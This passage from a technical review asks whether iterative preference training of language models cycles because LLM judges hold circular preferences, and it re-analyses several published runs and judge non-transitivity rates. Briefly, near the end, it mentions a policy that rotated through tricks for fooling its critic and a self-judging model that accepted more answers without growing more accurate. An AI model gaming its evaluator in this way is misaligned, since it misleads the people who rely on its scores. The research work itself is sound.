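Changing the number of comparisons per round also helps to distinguish a quasi-cycle from a steady cycle. The size of a quasi-cycle's swings is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so four times as many comparisons should halve the swings without changing their period, whereas a steady cycle should stay about the same size. The comparisons have to be new each round, because noise that stays fixed for a whole run, as in Chen and colleagues' simulations, changes the game being played but doesn't provide the repeated pushes that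 sustain a quasi-cycle.

Circular preferences can cause a quasi-cycle, but they may be too weak to keep the policy moving by themselves. A quasi-cycle can also be unrelated to them, because sampling noise could sustain an oscillation caused by old data in the same way.

### Experiments that separate the causes

The test that takes the least compute is to rescore the saved answers with one frozen judge, since this requires no training. If the swings remain, the developer can resume training several times from the same checkpoint, changing one thing each time. For example, they might reshuffle the prompts in one run, hold the learning rate constant in another, and use only fresh comparisons in a third.

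Repeating the run with new random seeds separates chance from the other causes. Peaks caused by noise will move to different rounds, while those caused by restarts or a change of judge will stay in the same rounds. The early peaks of a real cycle will also stay in the same rounds if every run starts from the same policy. The prompt order has to stay the same across runs, or the developer won't know whether the new seed or the new order moved the peaks.

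Changing the step strength is more informative. With a fully refreshed reference, halving a small step should roughly double the period of a cycle caused by circular preferences. In the earlier example with small steps, the formula gives an increase from 37 rounds to 73. The three-style run uses larger steps, so its period increases from 12 rounds to only about 22. A cycle caused by the prompt order would keep the same period. If the cycle arises because the judge is also learning, halving only the policy's step lengthens the period less, from 28 rounds to about 41 in the earlier discriminator example.

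This test is harder to interpret when part of the reference stays fixed. With $\alpha=0.45$ and $\beta\lambda=8$, halving the step stops the cycle, which a developer might take as evidence of overshooting.

PCA plots can also make the test misleading. A random walk produces waves in these plots that always stretch to fit the length of the run, so a developer who halves the step and trains for twice as many rounds will see the apparent period double even if there is no real cycle. The developer has to measure the period from win rates or answer styles instead.

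| Cause | Typical trace | Effect of halving the step | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular preferences, fully refreshed reference | Styles return in the same order | Period roughly doubles | Change the step strength |
| Circular preferences with damping and noise | Irregular laps that lose their timing | Longer laps, smaller swings | Use more comparisons per round |
| Evaluation noise | Peaks about three rounds apart | None | Score on two sets of prompts |
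| Fixed prompt order | Repeats with each pass through the prompts | Same period, smaller swings | Reshuffle the prompts |
| Learning-rate restarts | Scores drop after each restart | Same period | Hold the rate constant |
| Change of judge | Jump or reversal at the change | Same date | Rescore, then resume with the old judge |
| Old data | Repeated overshooting, with laps several times the delay | Somewhat longer laps that die out faster | Train on fresh comparisons |
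| Steps too large | Often up one round and down the next | Swings shrink or stop | Reduce the step further |
| PCA plot | Smooth arcs that span the whole run | Same arcs | Measure distances in the full space |

A stronger pull toward a fixed reference damps swings from prompt order, old data, circular preferences and a judge that keeps learning, so it is a poor way to tell these causes apart. It can, however, worsen swings from overshooting. In the two-road game, keeping half of the reference fixed without reducing the step changes the multiplier from −1.5 to −2, so the swings grow faster.

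An average that settles while the run keeps going up and down doesn't point to circular preferences either. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) found that in congestion games, too, the average traffic on each road converged exactly to equilibrium even when the daily traffic was chaotic.

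## Have cycles been seen in real language-model runs?

There seems to be no convincing published example of a language model that cycled because its judge's preferences were circular. Some papers describe "oscillation" or "cycling", but other explanations are more likely. However, most runs last only three to five rounds, and papers usually report each checkpoint's benchmark score, not how the checkpoints do against one another, so a cycle could be missed.

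### Forty-two rounds under a fixed pairwise judge

The language-model experiment with the best chance of showing a cycle was Liu and colleagues' comparison of COMAL with iterative IPO and INPO. They trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, on about 64,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They split the prompts randomly into six subsets and used one per round. The INPO and COMAL runs lasted up to 42 rounds, or seven passes through the prompts. In each round, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, an 8-billion-parameter preference model compared every pair of answers, and training used the best and worst.

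The judge stayed fixed and compared two answers at a time, so its preferences could be circular. Choosing the best and worst answers from these comparisons doesn't remove any circularity, because how often an answer wins depends on which other answers the policy writes. The same judge compared the trained models with one another on AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark of 805 prompts.

Iterative IPO improved fastest at first, but it fell behind the other methods after one pass through the prompts, and its answers rapidly grew longer. The two INPO runs used different KL penalties, a weak one in INPO-Small and a stronger one in INPO-Large. INPO-Small made little progress between rounds 12 and 24 and even slipped slightly. Both runs got worse after round 30. COMAL branched off from INPO-Small after round 12, with a new reference policy and smaller steps, and kept improving until the sixth pass.

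Liu and colleagues suspect that INPO had converged or overfitted. They also report win rates for the best and last checkpoints of each run against the same opponents, which allows a rough check for rotation.

| Opponent | INPO-Small, best → last | INPO-Large, best → last | COMAL, best → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.7% → 68.6% | 77.0% → 70.4% | 74.5% → 74.5% |
| One pass of DPO | 66.2% → 61.1% | 69.8% → 63.0% | 70.6% → 67.8% |
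| One pass of IPO | 66.5% → 59.9% | 67.8% → 61.6% | 68.8% → 65.1% |
| Iterative IPO | 55.3% → 50.9% | 51.8% → 49.1% | 55.9% → 54.5% |

A policy that cycles gets worse against some kinds of answer and better against others. Both INPO runs got worse against all four opponents, which looks more like a general decline. Overfitting is a plausible cause, since by round 30 every prompt had been used in five rounds, with three passes over the data in each round. This check is weak, though, because picking the best checkpoint after the fact exaggerates the later drop, and all four opponents descend from the same starting model, so they may write in similar styles.

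Liu and colleagues compared the checkpoints of each run with seven fixed opponents, but plotted only the average of the seven win rates. Separate curves would have been a much better check for cycling, because they would have shown whether the win rates peaked at different times, and in what order.

The paper reports least about iterative IPO, the one method in the comparison that should spiral outward under a circular judge. It gives a run length of 42 rounds for INPO and COMAL but none for iterative IPO. The best and last iterative IPO checkpoints have identical win rates, to two decimal places, against the three weakest opponents, so they are almost certainly the same checkpoint. The run may therefore have ended while the model was still improving.

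### Loops between the trained models

We can also test Liu and colleagues' win rates for loops. The best COMAL checkpoint beat the best INPO-Small checkpoint with a 51.30% win rate, a margin of 1.30 points over 50%. INPO-Small beat INPO-Large by 3.79 points, and COMAL beat INPO-Large by 5.16. The loop sum is 1.30 + 3.79 − 5.16 = −0.07 points, so the first two margins add up to almost exactly the third. The next table gives all four loops among the iterative methods.

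| Models in the loop | Loop sum, best checkpoints | Loop sum, last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| COMAL, INPO-Small, INPO-Large | −0.07 | 0.31 |
| COMAL, INPO-Small, iterative IPO | 0.68 | 3.17 |
| COMAL, INPO-Large, iterative IPO | 1.06 | 2.93 |
| INPO-Small, INPO-Large, iterative IPO | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Every win rate in the paper corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 805, which confirms that each pair of models was compared 805 times. If the comparisons were independent, each loop sum would have a standard error of about 3 points. The models all answered the same prompts, so the standard error could be as low as 1.8 points if the judge's verdicts on each prompt fit a ranking of the models. None of the eight sums is clearly different from zero with either standard error. The test would reliably detect only loop sums of at least about 5 points with the smaller standard error, or about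 8.5 points with the larger one.

Loops that include one of the weaker models are larger. INPO-Large's best checkpoint beat the starting model by 27.0 points and iterative IPO beat it by 17.3, a difference of 9.7 points. But INPO-Large beat iterative IPO by only 1.8 points, so the loop sum is 7.9. Because the paper's main table contains 22 loops, a single loop should reach about 3 standard errors before we take it seriously. This one is between 2.8 and 4.5 standard errors, depending on how consistent the judge is within each prompt, so it may or may not meet that threshold.

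Even if the pattern is real, the models do not form a cycle. COMAL beat INPO-Small, which beat INPO-Large, which beat iterative IPO, and all four beat the three weaker models. INPO-Large did better against weak opponents than its results against strong ones would suggest.

These loops compare policies produced by different training methods, so they could not have shown a policy cycling. They test whether the judge's preferences between whole policies are circular, but averaging over prompts could hide circles on individual prompts. For example, the judge might prefer thorough answers to short ones on half the prompts and short ones to thorough ones on the other half. If the rest of the circle were reversed too, the loop sums would cancel. Averaging could also hide a policy's cycling if it went in opposite directions on different prompts.

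### A peak in the second of three rounds

*TPMM-DPO* describes "training oscillation" in iterative DPO. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. A reward model scored its answers, and the researchers then swapped the winner and loser in a random fraction of the pairs to imitate careless labelling. GPT-4.1-nano compared each checkpoint with the model as it was before preference training.

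| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

The judge in this experiment can't have had circular preferences. The reward model ranks answers by giving each one a single score, and randomly swapping labels can't make that ranking circular. With 10% of the labels swapped, the higher-scoring answer in any pair still wins 90% of the time. Swapping 70% reverses the ranking but doesn't create a cycle.

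The peak may partly be noise. With 1,000 test prompts, the drop from 61.5% to 59.7% is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 2 points. But on prompts from a different dataset, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, a drop less likely to be noise. The most likely explanation is that the policy learned from wrong labels and carried the errors into the next round, because each policy became the next reference. With clean labels, the win rate rose in all three rounds, which supports this explanation.

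To fix the drop, *TPMM-DPO* used a weighted merger of all past checkpoints as the reference. With 10% of the labels swapped, this raised the win rate after three rounds from 59.7% to 68.4%. A merged reference would probably damp a real cycle too, so the improvement doesn't show what caused the drop. It also helped almost as much with clean labels, raising the win rate from 63.9% to 70.8%.

### Self-rewarding runs and the shrinking gap

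*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports four rounds of self-rewarding training with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its win rate against a fixed GPT-4 model rose from 6.0% before preference training to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% after successive rounds. Over the same rounds, the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size.

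Wang and colleagues explain that DPO learns from the difference between the two answers. They prove that if the model's internal representations of the answers become alike, the part of the gradient that determines the direction of the update shrinks toward zero. Training then stalls, regardless of which answer the judge prefers.

A shrinking gap doesn't rule out cycling, because a cycling policy can go through the same phase. In the three-style run, two answers drawn at random from the starting policy differ in style 56% of the time. By round 10, when 86% of answers are friendly, they differ only 25% of the time, so the judge has nothing to choose between in most pairs. By round 13, the figure is back up to 48%. A developer would need more than four rounds to see whether the gap widens again.

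The theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* does rule out cycling, but only for its simplified reward, which is the log-probability the current policy gives an answer. With this reward and a step strength $\beta$, the exact update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,e^{\beta\log\pi_t(y)}=\pi_t(y)^{1+\beta}.$$

Raising every probability to the same power keeps the answers in the same order. The most likely answer gains probability each round, so the policy collapses onto it. Real self-rewarding models, however, grade their answers in words, and those grades may rank the answers differently than the probabilities do.

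Benchmark averages can make these runs look more erratic than they are. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used ordinary self-rewarding as a baseline, with three rounds of preference training on mathematical models of 7 and 72 billion parameters. The smaller model's average over six tests went from 51.9% to 50.2%, then 51.1% and 53.1%. The larger model's went from 57.1% to 58.7%, then 58.5% and 55.8%.

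Two of the six tests have only 30 and 40 problems but count as much as the others in the average. The smaller model's first dip comes from two fewer correct answers on each of these two tests. The larger model's final drop comes from six fewer correct answers in total. Without these two tests, the smaller model's average stays between 64.1% and 65.0%, and the larger model's between 69.3% and 69.8%.

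In Zhang and colleagues' own method, the model compares six candidates for each step of a solution, two at a time. Unlike grades, these comparisons can be circular. The average rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for the smaller model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the larger one, with one dip of 0.1 points. The paper doesn't report how often the comparisons formed a circle.

Runs can also level off when the judge is easy to fool. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model judged its own answers over five rounds. The share it accepted rose and then held near 90%, while the answers' accuracy stayed roughly flat.

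### An alternation without a circle

The most regular up-and-down pattern in these papers is in a baseline that Wang and colleagues barely discuss. In *SPIN*, a form of self-play, answers from a fixed dataset always win and the model's own answers always lose. Wang and colleagues ran it for four rounds, along with a variant, SPIN-Fair, that uses the worst of several model answers as the loser. The table gives the average answer length on AlpacaEval and the length-corrected win rate.

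| Round | SPIN, length | SPIN, win rate | SPIN-Fair, length | SPIN-Fair, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,712 | 5.6% | 1,555 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 1,150 | 7.1% | 1,239 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 1,705 | 5.0% | 1,736 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 1,404 | 8.9% | 1,398 | 9.8% |

Answer length alternates between rounds in both versions, and the win rate is higher in the rounds with shorter answers. SPIN-Fair's answers also alternate in length on a separate set of prompts, so the alternation isn't noise from the choice of test prompts.

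Circular preferences are an unlikely cause, because a fixed pairwise judge can't make exact iterative IPO alternate between two positions. SPIN's rule gives a simpler explanation. An answer loses because the current policy wrote it, so training pushes the policy away from whatever it does most. If its answers are too long, the losing answers are long, and training shortens future ones. If the step is too large, the answers become too short, and the next round lengthens them. The two-road game overshoots in the same way.

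Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Each round used a new batch of prompts and dataset answers, so differences between batches may have contributed. Repeating the runs with a smaller learning rate would help test the explanation, since overshooting should then shrink or disappear.

### Traits that keep growing

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) asked whether a trait grows when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, a mystical tone they call "bliss", and contempt for humanity. In their main preference-training experiment, each round trained the latest checkpoint on pairs in which its own answer was the winner and the original model's was the loser.

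The traits usually grew, and in some runs they reached an extreme and stayed there. Bliss grew strongly and contempt for humanity grew moderately, but a general tendency to give harmful advice hardly grew at all. When Roe and colleagues restarted training from the original model each round, the growth mostly disappeared.

This is steady drift, and the training rule makes it almost inevitable. The rule marks newer answers as preferred because they are newer. No judge evaluates the answers, so nothing can turn the policy back toward an earlier style. Each round pushes the policy further from the original model, but only if training continues from the latest checkpoint.

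The experiments also show that a single run is weak evidence. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing only if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100, because smaller changes could be noise. They then repeated several runs of ordinary fine-tuning in which a trait had grown. When they kept the same starting model and changed only the later random choices, the growth reappeared in about 25% of the repeats. When they also retrained the starting model, it reappeared in fewer than 1%. A rise and fall seen in only one run might likewise fail to reappear if the run were repeated.

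### Questions that come back

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of self-play between two language models, uses the phrase "cross-iteration mode cycling". One model, the *challenger*, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the *solver*, answers them. The challenger receives the highest reward when the solver's answers to a question agree about half the time, which suggests that the question is difficult but solvable. The solver then trains on those questions, treating its most common answer to each as correct.

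In an earlier system of this kind, R-Zero, the challenger avoided repetition only within the current batch. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar questions from earlier rounds. Over five rounds, the share that repeated an earlier question rose from 71% to 84%. The 4-billion-parameter solver's accuracy peaked at 49.1% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five, close to its 42.6% before training.

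The curve rises and then falls, but neither measurement shows that the system returned to an earlier state. A challenger that keeps generating the same few questions would also have a high repetition rate. The challenger's outputs remained unusually predictable throughout, which fits that explanation better than cycling through different topics. The repetition rate also tends to rise as the collection of old questions grows, even if the challenger doesn't change, because there are more old questions for each new one to match.

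Li and colleagues don't report comparing the new questions with each earlier round separately, which they would need to do to detect cycling. In a cycle, the new questions would resemble those from an older round more than those from the round just before.

A cycle is possible in such a system even without circular preferences. The solver learns to answer one kind of question, the challenger switches to another, and the solver forgets the first kind, so the old questions become worth asking again. Li and colleagues' remedies would reduce this cycling. They penalize the challenger for questions similar to any earlier ones and take 30% of the solver's training data from earlier rounds. With these changes, the repetition rate fell from 59% to 53%, and accuracy reached 52.6% after five rounds.

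They also published something close to a checkpoint matrix. It gives the accuracy of every solver on 200 questions from each round's challenger.

| Questions from | Untrained | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | Solver 4 | Solver 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 47.5% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 58.5% | 58.0% | 60.5% |
| Round 2 | 44.0% | 50.5% | 54.0% | 52.5% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Round 3 | 46.5% | 47.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% | 53.0% | 56.5% |
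| Round 4 | 40.0% | 43.5% | 44.0% | 48.0% | 51.5% | 51.0% |
| Round 5 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.0% | 47.0% | 50.5% |

If solvers were forgetting old questions, accuracy would fall somewhere along a row. It falls in five of the 25 steps from one solver to the next, but never by more than 1.5 points, or three questions. This is good evidence of progress without much forgetting. But the matrix covers only the improved system. The same table for R-Zero, which supposedly cycles, would have been far more informative.

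Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov described the closest thing so far to a reported cycle in a language model, a policy that rotated through a fixed set of tricks for fooling its critic. The critic was learning at the same time, so that case doesn't show preference-driven cycling either.

### Were the runs long enough?

Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors preferences, an exact round of iterative IPO rotates the policy by less than 90 degrees. Three rounds therefore complete less than three quarters of a cycle, however large the steps. A policy that switches entirely from one style to the next could complete a cycle faster, but it would look like a series of collapses.

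The loop test needs about two thirds of a lap. The next table gives the step strength required to cover that distance when the current policy replaces the reference every round and supplies all the opponents. Iterative DPO needs about a quarter of that step strength.

| Rounds in the run | Step strength needed if each style beats the next 60% of the time | If 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98 | 196 |
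| 4 | 30 | 60 |
| 5 | 19 | 38 |
| 42 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Liu and colleagues' nominal step strength for iterative IPO and INPO-Small was 500, which seems more than enough. But an exact step of that size would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{50}$ for a ten-point advantage in win rate, and real training doesn't come close to that in one round. What matters is the *effective* step strength. For small steps, we can estimate it from

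$$\beta_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{w-\tfrac12}{v},$$

where $w$ is the new checkpoint's win rate over the previous one and $v$ is the variance, within a prompt, of the answers' win rates against the current policy. In the first round of the three-style example, $w$ is 0.5127 and $v$ is 0.00256, which gives the correct value of 5.

Suppose each checkpoint in a real run beats its predecessor 52% of the time, and win rates for different answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 15 points. The effective step strength is then about 0.9. If each style beats the next 60% of the time, a lap takes about 120 rounds, so 42 rounds cover only a third of it. If the standard deviation is instead 5 points, the effective step strength is 8 and a lap takes about 15 rounds. Liu and colleagues' judge compared every pair among five answers to each prompt, so their training data could be used to estimate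 $v$ roughly. They don't report $v$ or the win rate of each checkpoint over the one before.

INPO's pull toward a fixed reference would not have hidden a strong circle in these runs. If each style beats the next 60% of the time and the effective steps are small, INPO-Small would keep about 93% of its swing after a full lap, and INPO-Large about 70%. A strong circle shared by most prompts should therefore have produced repeated swings, if the effective steps were large enough for a lap. Liu and colleagues report none, which is modest evidence that their judge had no such circle. It provides little evidence about circles that are weak, slow, or different from prompt to prompt.

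In the other runs, no cycle was found mostly because no one checked for one, or because the setup kept circular preferences from having any effect.

| Run | Rounds of training | What decides which answer wins | Could the published record show a preference-driven cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, INPO and COMAL | Up to 42 | Fixed pairwise judge | Only a strong one, because the curves average over seven opponents |
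| Liu and colleagues, iterative IPO | Not stated | Fixed pairwise judge | Unclear without the length of the run |
| *TPMM-DPO* | 3 | Reward model, with random swaps | No, because the judge has a ranking |
| Wang and colleagues, self-rewarding | 4 | The policy's own grades | No, because the grades form a ranking within each round |
| Zhang and colleagues, pairwise method | 3 | The policy's own comparisons | No, because the record contains only test scores |
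| Roe and colleagues, continued DPO | Several | Newer answers always win | No, because there is no judge |
| Li and colleagues, R-Zero baseline | 5 | Rewards that depend on the solver's answers | No, because there is no preference judge |

Liu and colleagues released their code and trained models. Other researchers could repeat the iterative IPO run with the same judge for a known number of rounds, save every checkpoint, and compare the checkpoints directly. One round took about five hours on eight graphics cards, so a 42-round run would take around nine days.

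## What does a confirmed cycle say about the preference data or the judge?

Suppose someone repeats Liu and colleagues' iterative IPO run, finds that the policy keeps returning to the same styles in the same order, and rules out noise, prompt order, old data and oversized steps as the cause. Their conclusions about the judge will depend on what kind of judge they used.

### From the cycle to the judge's preferences

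A cycle is clear evidence of circular preferences only if the judge was fixed and compared answers directly. A judge that keeps learning can cause a cycle by itself. A fixed judge that gives each answer one score can't have circular preferences, so a cycle under it must have another cause.

For such a judge, the theory implies that if the policy keeps cycling, no answer beats every other answer more than half the time. This holds for a loop that takes small enough steps and in which the current policy supplies all the opponents and replaces the reference every round. If one answer did beat all the others, it would have a positive payoff against any mixed policy, so its share would grow every round until the policy gave almost nothing else.

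It follows that some answers beat one another in a circle. If we keep moving from an answer to one that beats it, we must eventually return to an earlier answer, because the list of answers is finite. If the resulting circle has more than three members, either the first beats the third, which makes a circle of three, or the third beats the first, and dropping the second leaves a shorter circle. Repeating this step eventually leaves a circle of three. Leaving ties aside, a persistent cycle therefore implies at least one circle of three answers. A loop between checkpoints does not, because policies that mix several answers can form a loop even when the judge ranks the answers consistently.

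A cycle supports a weaker conclusion if part of the reference stays fixed. The earlier judge that prefers A to both B and C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time, has a clear ranking, but its cyclic component is 16 points per pair. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=10$, a reference that makes C nearly 700 times as likely as B produces a resting point where A, B and C are equally likely, and small deviations from it grow by 7% per round. Such a reference is contrived, but the example shows that a cycle in this setting proves only that the judge has a cyclic component.

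In either case, the finding applies only to the answers this policy writes on the prompts where it cycles. The preference data may contain no circle. If people compared only two answers to each prompt, their data can't contain a circle on any prompt, so the judge must have introduced the circle when generalising to new answers. The data may also contain circles among answers the policy never writes, which would not show up in training.

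### People who each have a ranking

Munos and colleagues' example showed that a population's preferences can be circular even when no individual's are. The simplest case, the *Condorcet paradox*, needs only three people.

| Person | Ranking, best first | Thorough beats short? | Friendly beats thorough? | Short beats friendly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friendly, thorough, short | Yes | Yes | No |
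| 2 | Thorough, short, friendly | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Short, friendly, thorough | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | None | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 |

A judge that reproduces these votes prefers each style to the next 67% of the time. With a step size of 5 and a fully refreshed reference, the policy would take about 14 rounds to complete one cycle.

Disagreement among people with consistent rankings can only produce a circle of limited strength. Each person's ranking agrees with at most two of the three links, so the three win rates can't add up to more than 200%, and the loop sum of the margins can't exceed 50 points. The three-style judge used throughout has win rates of 70%, which add up to 210%, so no group of consistent people could produce it. A loop sum reliably above 50 points means that at least some individuals' verdicts are circular.

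Below that limit, the win rates can't show whether disagreement between people caused the circle, because some mixture of rankings always fits the win rates among three answers. The developer needs to know who made each comparison. If the circle appears in the pooled votes but not in the individual votes of people who judged all three pairs, the cause is disagreement between people.

A language model's choices can resemble those of a group whose members rank things differently. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to choose between pairs of items in four tasks: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items. The models saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the question. A single ranking with random noise could not explain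 the choices, even when the wording and order stayed the same. A statistical model that switches between several rankings often predicted held-out choices better.

Chawla and colleagues use a stricter test than a search for cycles. If preferences come from a single noisy ranking, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and B beats C. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time, the preferences fail the test without forming a cycle. They note that their method can't distinguish several rankings from errors that are correlated across items.

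*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested language models' choices between descriptions of moral violations against three probabilistic versions of transitivity, and balanced the order of presentation. The choices often did not fit on a single scale of moral seriousness.

### One judge with several criteria

A single judge can reproduce the Condorcet paradox by weighing several criteria. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, describe three answers to an open-ended question:

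| Answer | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

If the judge prefers the answer that is better on two of the three criteria, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with the criteria in place of the voters. A judge that followed this rule exactly would always make the same choice for each pair, so every win rate would be 100% and the loop sum would be 150 points, far above the limit for a group of consistent people. But if the judge used one criterion chosen at random for each comparison, the win rates would be 67%, as with the three voters.

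Asking the judge to grade each criterion separately would help tell these cases apart. If adding up the grades produces a clear ranking, the cycle comes from how the judge combines the criteria.

### Verdicts with no preference behind them

Some circles come from verdicts that have little to do with the answers' quality. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the order of the answers matters by having GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare different models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, twice in each order. For three closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs on 217 prompts, and one of these prompts produced a circle. Of the other 588 prompts, where at least one verdict depended on the order, 22 produced a circle.

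Position bias therefore explains most of the circles in this comparison. Xu and colleagues found that averaging both orders, instead of choosing one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%. Asking the judge to reason step by step made its verdicts less dependent on order but raised the number of circles from 23 to 47.

Position bias can also hide cycles. If a developer always shows the answer from the lower-numbered checkpoint first, a judge that always picks the first answer produces a ranking of the checkpoints with no cycles.

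Cycles can also arise easily when a judge gives arbitrary verdicts on answers of nearly equal quality. *S-SPPO* found that PairRM, the judge in Wu and colleagues' self-play runs, often gave extreme win probabilities to answers that were almost identical in meaning. If the judge is deterministic, repeating the comparisons produces the same cycle every time, which can look like a firm preference.

As a remedy, *S-SPPO* shrinks each target win probability toward 50%, and shrinks it more when the two answers are more similar. If an embedding model rates their similarity at 0.9, a 95% win probability becomes 54.5%. This weakens arbitrary cycles, but it could also weaken a justified preference between two answers that differ only in one crucial number. The experiments did not count cycles before and after the change, so they don't show whether removing cycles caused the improvement.

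Arbitrary verdicts are unlikely to cause a cycle between recognisable styles. Suppose each style has 20 equally common wordings, and the judge's verdict on each pair of wordings was fixed by a coin flip. One style's win rate against another then averages 400 verdicts and would typically be only 2.5 points from 50%. A cycle between short, thorough and friendly answers needs verdicts that favour the same style across many wordings.

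| Source of the circle | What the verdicts look like | Test |
|---|---|---|
| People with different rankings | A circle in the pooled votes but not in most individuals' votes | Separate the votes by person |
| One judge with several criteria | The same circle in both orders and after rewording | Grade each criterion separately |
| Position bias | Winners change with the order | Judge both orders |
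| Arbitrary verdicts on near-equal answers | The circle changes when the wording changes | Paraphrase the answers |

### How often do judges produce circles?

Published cycle rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. The next table gives the share of triples that formed a cycle. If every verdict were a coin flip, the share would be 25%.

| Study | Judge | Circular triples |
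|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.2–2.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.2–2.0% |
| Summaries, judged for coherence | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% |
| Summaries, judged for coherence | GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% |
| Summaries, judged for coherence | Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% |
| Summaries, judged for coherence | Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% |

Xu and colleagues report much higher headline figures, up to 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo and 22.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. But they treat win probabilities between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties, and they count a triple as non-transitive if A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. A judge that can't detect small differences will produce many such triples even if its preferences contain no cycles.

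GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate also shows that a judge can produce few circles and still be a poor judge. Its verdicts depended on the answers' position for more than 96% of prompts. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases decided the outcome once both orders were averaged. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer would never produce a circle.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had each judge compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, with three verdicts per pair. Because three is odd, the two orders of presenting a pair can't have been used equally often. Few triples of summaries were circular, but between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one circular triple for coherence, and up to 67% did for fluency.

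Eight summaries contain 56 triples, so even a low rate of circular triples can put a circle in many documents. If each triple had an independent 0.8% chance of being circular, 36% of documents would contain a circle, close to the 33% observed for Llama. At Mistral's rate of 4.1%, independence would put a circle in about 90% of documents, but only 50% had one, so Mistral's circles were concentrated in fewer documents. In its worst document, 17 triples were circular, compared with 14 expected if coin flips decided every comparison and a maximum possible of 20.

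*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports higher rates: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It treats some triples as untestable because the first two verdicts already rule out a circle. If the rates leave those triples out, random verdicts would produce a rate of 50% instead of 25%.

Yu and colleagues found the highest figures, with 68% non-transitivity in Qwen2.5-Max and 82% in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured the share of answers that belong to a group linked by circular preferences, including links through ties. If seven answers are perfectly ranked except that the worst beats the best, all seven belong to one circular group, so this measure gives 100%, although only 5 of the 35 triples are circular.

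All the judges in these measurements date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current models. The measurements also compare answers from different systems, which usually differ more in quality than answers from one policy. Xu et al. and Gupta and Kumar both find more circles when answers are closer in quality, so comparing a policy's own answers may produce more circles than these rates suggest.

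### What does a single score leave out?

A reward model removes any cycles in the comparisons it learns from, because it gives each answer a single score. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calculated how much information this discards. When win rates are not too far from 50%, the information lost per comparison is about one eighth of the average squared cyclic component, measured in log-odds. For the three-style judge, this formula gives 0.13 bits, and the exact loss is 0.12 bits.

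Scores lose far less information when they summarise real human votes. Xing analysed about 15,000 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where each model had a true score and only sampling noise produced cycles. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the best-fitting scores lose only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and noise probably accounts for more than half of that.

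Human preferences between answers may be more circular than this result suggests. The votes compare models, so they average over many prompts and people, and cycles that run in opposite directions on different prompts would cancel. Averaging can also create a small cyclic component in log-odds even when no individual's preferences have one. The result also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side.

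Xing suggests that a cyclic component can also arise because people notice some differences more easily than others. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. A's advantages are subtle, so people prefer A to B and A to C only 60% of the time, but B's advantage over C is obvious, so people prefer B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, yet a reward model fitted to all three pairs with equal weight ranks B above A.

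Uneven attention of this kind can't sustain a cycle in a fully refreshed loop with small steps, because A still beats both alternatives. A persistent cycle therefore needs another cause, such as disagreement or a bias that reverses some majorities.

### Separating the score from the circle

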